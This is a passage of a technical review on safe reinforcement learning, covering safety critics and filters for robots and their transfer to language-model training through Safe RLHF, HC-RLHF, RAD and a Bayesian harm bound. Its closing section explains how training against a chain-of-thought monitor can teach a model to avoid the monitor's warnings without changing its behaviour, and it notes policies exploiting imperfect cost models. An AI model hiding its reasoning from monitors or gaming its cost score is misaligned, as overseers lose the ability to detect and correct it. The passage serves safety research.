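Mixed data do not solve the problem for a policy that is still learning. Nakamura and colleagues assume that the task policy is already trained and stays fixed while the critic trains. If it did change, half of the critic's data would describe an outdated policy. The filter can also steer the robot into situations that are unfamiliar to the task policy. From one starting position, the robot still stalled in 60% of attempts, and the researchers attribute some of these failures to this effect.

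A fallback policy can have the same gaps as a critic. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent explores with a goal-seeking policy and switches to a pretrained safety policy when it detects danger. With one pretrained safety policy, the agent made no mistakes in three runs, and with another it made more than 25. In a cart-pole task, every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control. The agent had recognised the danger but switched too late, and the safety policy seems to have had little practice in those states. The paper suggests training the safety policy further during exploration, which would give it relevant data but require it to learn in the most dangerous situations.

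### Starting with failures from elsewhere

If a critic starts with no failures in its data, the agent has to cause some before the critic can learn to predict them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, a filter with a pretrained critic kept violations close to zero on a large navigation map. When the critic instead learned alongside the policy, the agent still caused violations, but 87% fewer in total than a comparable learner without a safety mechanism and 83% fewer than one with a Lagrangian penalty.

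Pretraining the risk estimate still requires examples of failure, which may come from a simulator, from staged accidents like those used for Recovery RL, or from logs of past accidents. When the agent is a car, Gao and colleagues suggest building their memory of unsafe states from existing records, because driving into such states to collect them would be unacceptable. The records then need reweighting, because the drivers who produced them did not behave like the new policy.

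Failures simulated in a learned model do no damage in the real environment, so the algorithm can seek them out. Eisele and colleagues train Dyna-SAuR's filter entirely in such a model and start many simulated episodes from recorded episodes that either failed or had a high return. The failed episodes show where the filter does not yet work, and the high-return episodes show where an overcautious filter would reduce reward the most. When the researchers removed this selection in the cart-pole task, the agent had more failures in the real environment and a slightly lower return.

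With the full method, the cart-pole agent failed at most once per run, not counting any failures in the initial data. Because the filter also forbids regions where the model is uncertain, it can start with many false alarms, which only new data can remove. This worked well for the cart-pole, which has four state variables, but less well for a walking robot with seventeen, whose return stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues consider the slow expansion of the permitted region a limitation of the method.

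An informative prior requires only knowledge, such as an engineer's estimate of how slippery the ramp is, and it causes no accidents if it is right. If it is too optimistic, the robot falls and uses the data from those falls to correct it.

### Keeping old failures in the data

A neural network, unlike a table of counts, can forget failures once they become rare in its data. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes a cycle in which the agent learns to avoid an accident, forgets why, and has the accident again. To break the cycle, the paper's method trains a separate network to predict whether an accident is likely within a fixed number of steps, and subtracts this prediction from the Q-learning target. The method trains this network on one store of safe states and one of dangerous states, and never deletes anything from the dangerous store.

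*Trial without Error* (2017) found signs of the same forgetting in the game Pong. A human overseer first blocked every action that counted as catastrophic, and the agent received a penalty for attempting one. The experiment then measured how often the trained agent still attempted these actions.

| Policy | Still learning: attempts per episode | Learning switched off: attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
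| Stochastic | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Deterministic | 0.079 | 0 |

The deterministic agent had learned to avoid catastrophes completely, and it lost this ability only when it kept learning. It also did worse than the stochastic agent, possibly because it went for long periods without attempting a catastrophe and so got no new data about them. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need its filter indefinitely, even if it now rarely attempts catastrophes.

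Keeping records of old failures requires no new harm, and FAITH's replay buffer also keeps them. But old crashes can cause false alarms in states that the policy has since learned to handle. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, store only the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited, so their data matches the agent's current behaviour but can leave out older dangers.

### Letting the critic keep up

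If the policy changes a little at a time, the critic's data stay relevant for longer. Gao and colleagues limit each policy update to a small region around the previous policy for this reason. They prove that the expected cost after an update is at most

$$d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $d$ is the budget, $I$ is the total cost that the memory adds, $\varphi$ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and $\epsilon_C$ is the most that the new policy's actions change the expected cost in any state. The last term grows with the square root of $\varphi$, so an engineer who wants to halve it has to make the permitted change four times smaller. With a discount of 0.99, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, so the bound can be far above the budget even for small updates.

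Other algorithms train the critic and the policy in turns. Dyna-SAuR trains a new filter until it passes an evaluation in the learned model, and only then lets the task policy use it. Slow or alternating updates do no harm beyond taking more time, but they cannot let the agent try an action that the filter never permits. The proof that Gao and colleagues' cost estimates eventually become correct assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which a strict filter prevents.

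### Running the filter only part of the time

The direct way to correct a false alarm is to let the agent take the blocked action occasionally. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) do this in *CrossSafe*, where they train a single filter for several two-armed robots. In simulation, each robot performs tasks such as stacking blocks, guided by a planner that does not account for a box on the table. They train five versions of the filter, each on four of five robots. Each version's critic first learns from 400 episodes without a filter, including collisions. After every 1,024 training steps, the algorithm collects three new episodes, each with the filter active with probability 0.8. Otherwise the planner controls the robot alone, with occasional random disturbances. In 30% of training scenes the box stands out of the way, so the critic also learns from harmless movements.

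The finished filter lowered the share of episodes with a collision from 64.1% to 39.8% for robots it had trained on, and to 49.8% for robots it had not. The share of completed tasks also fell, from 32.2% to 23.7% for the first group and 29.4% for the second. For one of the five robots, collisions became slightly more frequent with a filter that had not trained on that robot. Tabbara and colleagues did not compare different probabilities, so their results do not show whether the unfiltered episodes helped or whether 0.8 is a good choice.

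By a rough estimate, about 45% of unfiltered episodes include a collision, compared with about 28% of episodes under the finished filter. This assumes that, whenever the box is in its way, the planner collides as often in training as in the tests. Switching off this filter adds relatively few collisions because the filter prevents relatively few. If a filter prevented nearly every collision, running without it in a fifth of all episodes would cause almost all the collisions that remained.

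Unfiltered steps also correct false alarms slowly. Suppose the delivery robot has five actions and, in 5% of its steps, ignores the filter and picks one at random, as the agents with the counting shield did. It then tries the closed ramp in about 1% of its visits, so the 99 safe tries take around 9,900 visits. If the ramp's true risk is 0.5%, the robot falls an average of 0.5 times over that many tries. If the filter was right to close the ramp and the true risk is 5%, it falls about five times. The robot can't distinguish these cases in advance, so it can correct its false alarms only by accepting accidents on some actions that really are dangerous.

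### Testing actions that the critic has not learned from

An audit checks the critic against outcomes outside its training data. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) builds this check into a training method. The method searches for cases in which the agent behaves unsafely, adjusts the agent and the critic together until the critic classifies those cases as unsafe, and then searches again.

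An audit's result depends heavily on which actions are tested. In the example with twenty dangerous actions, an audit of randomly chosen actions would show that the filter wrongly passes 4.8% of them, which may look tolerable. An audit of the actions that the trained policy proposes would show the 62%. The audit also has to be repeated as the policy changes, since each new version can expose new errors in the filter.

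Testing against recorded data causes no further harm, but it covers only actions that somebody has already taken. A simulator can test any action whose danger it reproduces. On a real robot, showing with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below 1% takes 299 tries in a row without an accident. If the true risk is 5%, the test will probably cause an accident, after about 20 tries on average.

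## Can the same methods train language models?

A language model can usually write a harmful answer during training without hurting anyone, because the answer goes only to a program and perhaps a few paid readers. So one of the main reasons for filtering a robot's actions during training usually doesn't apply to language models. But no sensor can detect harm in a text the way one can detect a robot's collision.

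### Translating the parts

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. Many training methods instead treat the whole answer as one action. If the model can use tools, an action may also be a command that a computer runs.

Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so counting transitions, as RCRL does, would teach the model nothing. The model doesn't know how harmful the finished answer will be. When a user replies or a tool runs a command, however, the outcome is uncertain, so the agent needs to estimate risk several steps ahead, as a robot does.

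The number of possible actions is also far larger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ different answers of 100 tokens. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that constrained methods from traditional reinforcement learning often do not transfer to language models, because the action space is too large and each gradient takes too much computation. A filter can still check an answer the model has already written, but it cannot list all the acceptable answers.

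There is also no list of unsafe states for text. RCRL's robot could see which nearby cells were unsafe, but a language model's risk estimate has to come from human judgements. The estimate is usually a cost model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a harm score.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models with a reward. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers with high predicted reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version so its language does not degrade. In the standard version of RLHF, a single preference covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when someone asks for help with a crime.

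In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The labelling scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), which also reports an early Lagrangian training run on the same language model. Annotators agreed more often on helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

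The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings and the cost model from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the cost model $C$ minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term depends only on the difference between the two costs, so costs of 12 and 10 fit a ranking exactly as well as costs of 2 and 0. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

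Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. They set $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two. An average limit has the weakness familiar from robots. If nine answers have a cost of −6 and the tenth a cost of 20, the average is −3.4, so even the stricter limit allows the harmful answer.

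The multiplier follows the Lagrangian scheme described earlier, but its update applies to the logarithm:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[C]+d\big)$$

This keeps $\lambda$ positive, but a small multiplier changes slowly. With $\alpha=0.04$ and an average cost 5 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.22 in one update, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.102. If the multiplier shrinks while the model behaves well, the penalty will take a long time to grow back when harmful answers reappear.

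### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, they collected answers from the current model, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

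The model also became more helpful, so it did not become safe simply by refusing everything. Based on human judgments, its Elo score, a rating computed from pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat the original model in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

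These figures measure the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels, so they do not show how much the constraint contributed. In a more informative comparison, using answers from the first round, conventional RLHF improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations. If the multiplier settled at some value, a fixed weight equal to that value would give the same objective, so the advantage must come from finding a good weight or changing it during training.

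In the last round, the cost model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly and classified 86% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. A language model trained against such an imperfect score can learn to write answers whose harm the score underestimates, which is the selection effect seen with robots. Collecting new labels in every round helps because people then judge the kinds of answers the current model tends to write.

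When the researchers used the output of a safety classifier as a simpler cost signal, the model became less harmful, but the improvement was much smaller than with the full cost model. This resembles the difficulty of training a safety critic on yes-or-no failures. The full cost model is also trained on rankings, which show which of two harmful answers is worse.

Later work has kept most of this design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier scheme to models that process images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. It also argues that cost models trained on preferences react to keywords and score some safe answers as unsafe.

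### A confidence bound on the average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the language model under a pessimistic limit:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C]+K\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C]\le\tau$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs in a sample of answers, $\tau$ is the highest permitted average cost, and $K$ depends on the sample sizes and the required confidence. After training, the algorithm tests the model on held-out prompts. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost and returns the model only if the bound is no higher than $\tau$. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

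Suppose the test uses 4,000 prompts, the costs have a standard deviation of 10 and the required confidence is 90%. The bound is then the measured average plus $1.28\times10/\sqrt{4000}$, or about 0.2. This margin accounts for the chance that the test prompts were unusually easy, but not for errors in the cost model. The theorem defines a safe model as one whose average score from that same cost model is low enough, so the test will miss any type of harm that the cost model misses.

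The zero point is also less reliable than in Safe RLHF, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the terms that use safety labels. Rankings do not determine where zero lies, yet in the experiments, every answer with a cost above zero counts as harmful. The guarantee also depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as in training, and an attacker has good reason to send a different mix.

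In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, every model passed the safety test and none was found unsafe on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be about 4%, so the result supports the theorem. In a second experiment, the researchers trained one model per method at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

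GPT-4 compared answers from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answers less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, and more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. The difference in harmlessness could be due to chance. HC-RLHF also aims for a lower average cost during training than Safe RLHF does at the same limit, so any real advantage may come partly from the stricter target.

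For language models, researchers have studied uncertainty in learned scores mainly for reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes methods that train an ensemble of reward models and use the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. An ensemble of cost models could use the highest score, as some ensembles of safety critics do.

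### Limiting the worst answers

Penalising only costs above zero would stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. In the example with nine costs of −6 and one of 20, the average of $\max\{0,C\}$ is 2, so the harmful answer counts in full. Requiring this average to be zero would rule out every answer that the cost model scores as harmful. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this limit is hard to meet with neural networks because it covers every possible answer, and therefore also limits the average cost instead.

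Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the distribution of costs instead. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model and of the original model from lowest to highest and compares them at each position. If $Q_\pi(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of the new model's answers does not exceed, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ is the same for the original model, the constraint is

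$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\}\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The weight $w$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights treat all answers alike, while putting all the weight on the highest costs gives CVaR, the tail average used for robots. The constraint compares two models, so adding the same constant to every cost does not affect it.

However, the formula counts only improvements. Suppose the new model lowers the cost of the best 90% of answers by 12 and raises the cost of the worst 10% by 30. With equal weights, the integral is 10.8, which meets the paper's limit of 10 even though the worst answers have become much worse. Weighting only the worst tenth would detect this. The paper's guarantee requires that the new model is nowhere worse than the original, which the researchers say is typically almost true by the end of training.

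They trained a three-billion-parameter model, using three random seeds per setting. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model rated safe, and how often the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated RAD's answers less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's. The judge compared answers to requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training.

| Method and weighting | Rated safe by the cost model | HarmBench: less harmful | HarmBench: more harmful |
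|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, one quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

Constraining the distribution with equal weights did not help. Giving more weight to harmful answers did, though the CVaR version's advantage on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between seeds. The CVaR version also had a higher average cost and lower helpfulness scores than Safe RLHF, which is an expected trade-off for a better tail. The version that constrains a single quantile had the lowest share of safe answers according to the cost model, but it beat Safe RLHF according to the independent judge. The two measures of harm disagree too much to rely on either alone.

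*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another use of CVaR, in which the objective is the average reward over the lowest-reward fraction of answers. The objective has no separate cost, so an answer can fall in that fraction because it is useless or harmful.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses the gap between a machine's score and human judgement. It treats human annotators' harm scores as the truth and uses them to calibrate the model's outputs so that the tail risk stays at a chosen level. The method controls which outputs users receive without retraining the model, so the model's tendencies do not change.

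### A bound from the theories that remain plausible

All these methods rely on one learned score or a small group of them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose considering every theory of the world that remains plausible given the data, and rejecting an action if any of those theories predicts too much harm. A theory is a complete hypothesis about how the observations arise, and it gives a probability of harm for each action in each context.

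The method starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then sorts the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. Here is an example with four theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Fraction of the total so far | Predicted risk of harm |
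|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 30% | 0.33 | 2% |
| C | 8% | 0.08 | 40% |
| D | 2% | 0.02 | 90% |

With $\alpha=0.1$, only A and B are plausible, and the bound is the higher of their two risks, 2%. With $\alpha=0.05$, C is also plausible and the bound rises to 40%. With $\alpha=0.01$, the bound is 90%. The average risk over all four theories is 6.2%, so a bound with a large $\alpha$ can be less cautious than the average.

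If $I^\alpha$ is the set of plausible theories, $\tau^*$ the true theory and $D$ the data so far, the result is

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(H=1\mid x,\tau_i,D)$$

where $H=1$ means that harm occurs and $x$ is the context together with the proposed action. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the inequality holds at all times and for all actions with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory.

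The data come from the true theory, so they rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. As long as its probability stays above that level, it exceeds $\alpha$. Since the probabilities of all theories sum to 1, the true theory then qualifies as plausible, so the highest risk in the plausible set is at least the true risk.

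The bound does not require the data to be independent, so it applies to an agent whose actions change what it observes. However, Bengio and colleagues assume that the true theory is one of a countable set, that its prior probability is above zero, and that the system can calculate the probabilities exactly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take a similar worst-case approach to unknown transition probabilities, but they consider only different probabilities for a known list of states. The theories that Bengio and colleagues consider can differ in every respect, including what counts as harm.

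The experiment is much smaller than the proposal. An agent chooses among ten actions, each described by ten known yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the average reward. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the device explodes and the episode ends, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. The agent has at most 25 steps and treats each of the 1,024 possible lists as a theory.

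Across 10,000 episodes per setting, a very small $\alpha$ made the filter reject almost every action, so the agent had few explosions and little reward. A value close to 1 allowed most actions and led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the filter performed much like one that used the average risk over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment does not show a practical advantage over averaging.

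The guarantee requires a very small $\alpha$. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. For a language model, the number of relevant theories would be vastly larger, so the prior probability of the true one would be tiny. A prior that strongly favours good theories would help, but someone would have to supply it.

Bengio and colleagues list these obstacles themselves. They suggest training neural networks to approximate the probabilities and to search for cautious theories, but the networks' errors would weaken the bound. They also ask how to keep the agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator, and how to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event that can be assigned a probability. The 2024 paper leaves these problems open, and its experiment doesn't use a language model.

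### Rejecting an answer or lowering its reward

A filter for text could reject a harmful answer and ask the model for another. Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly rejecting 5% of the harmless ones. Then 52.5% of answers pass, so the model needs 1.9 attempts on average, and 9.5% of the answers that pass are harmful. Trying again takes only computing time. A refusal can serve as a fallback and needs less elaborate training than a robot's recovery policy, though it may be useless to the person who asked.

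What the model learns depends on which answers the algorithm uses. If it learns only which accepted answers earn more reward, training does not directly make it write fewer rejected ones, and half of its unfiltered answers may still be harmful. If it learns to imitate the accepted answers, the harmful share falls towards 9.5%. Further rounds of imitation will not remove the remaining harmful answers if the classifier always makes the same mistakes on the same answers.

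A penalty directly lowers the probability of harmful answers, and its effect on the model remains even when nobody is checking the answers. But a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, as with the delivery robot's shortcut, and the penalty does not block any individual answer.

The evidence from language models is almost entirely about penalties. Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF and RAD all lower the training objective when answers are scored as harmful. Their experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and harm scores for single answers. HC-RLHF's final test rejects a whole model, not an individual answer. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model answers, but they did not measure the effect of using these checks during training.

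The idea that a language model would learn better with a filter therefore rests on an analogy with drones and walking robots. The analogy is weakest when the model gives single answers, because a harmful draft does no damage and does not end the episode. It is stronger when the model uses tools, because a command can delete a file during training, just as a robot can fall. Even then, the theorem about perfect filters requires a known set of failures and a fixed filter, and a learned harm score provides neither.

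*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) freezes the language model and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer. This avoids the feedback between a changing policy and its data, but the model depends on this balancing step every time someone uses it.

### Training against a monitor

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer, producing a chain of thought. A monitor, often another language model, can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Using the monitor's warnings as a risk penalty can teach the model to avoid warnings without changing its behaviour. OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, so that it remains useful for detecting problems.

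The policy has not always worked. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes cases in which automated graders, language models whose scores help determine the reward, had access to the chains of thought of recent OpenAI models during part of their training. OpenAI presented evidence that the accidents had not made the models harder to monitor, and the outside reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on the chain of thought would make it less reliable, and says it is improving its processes to prevent further accidents.
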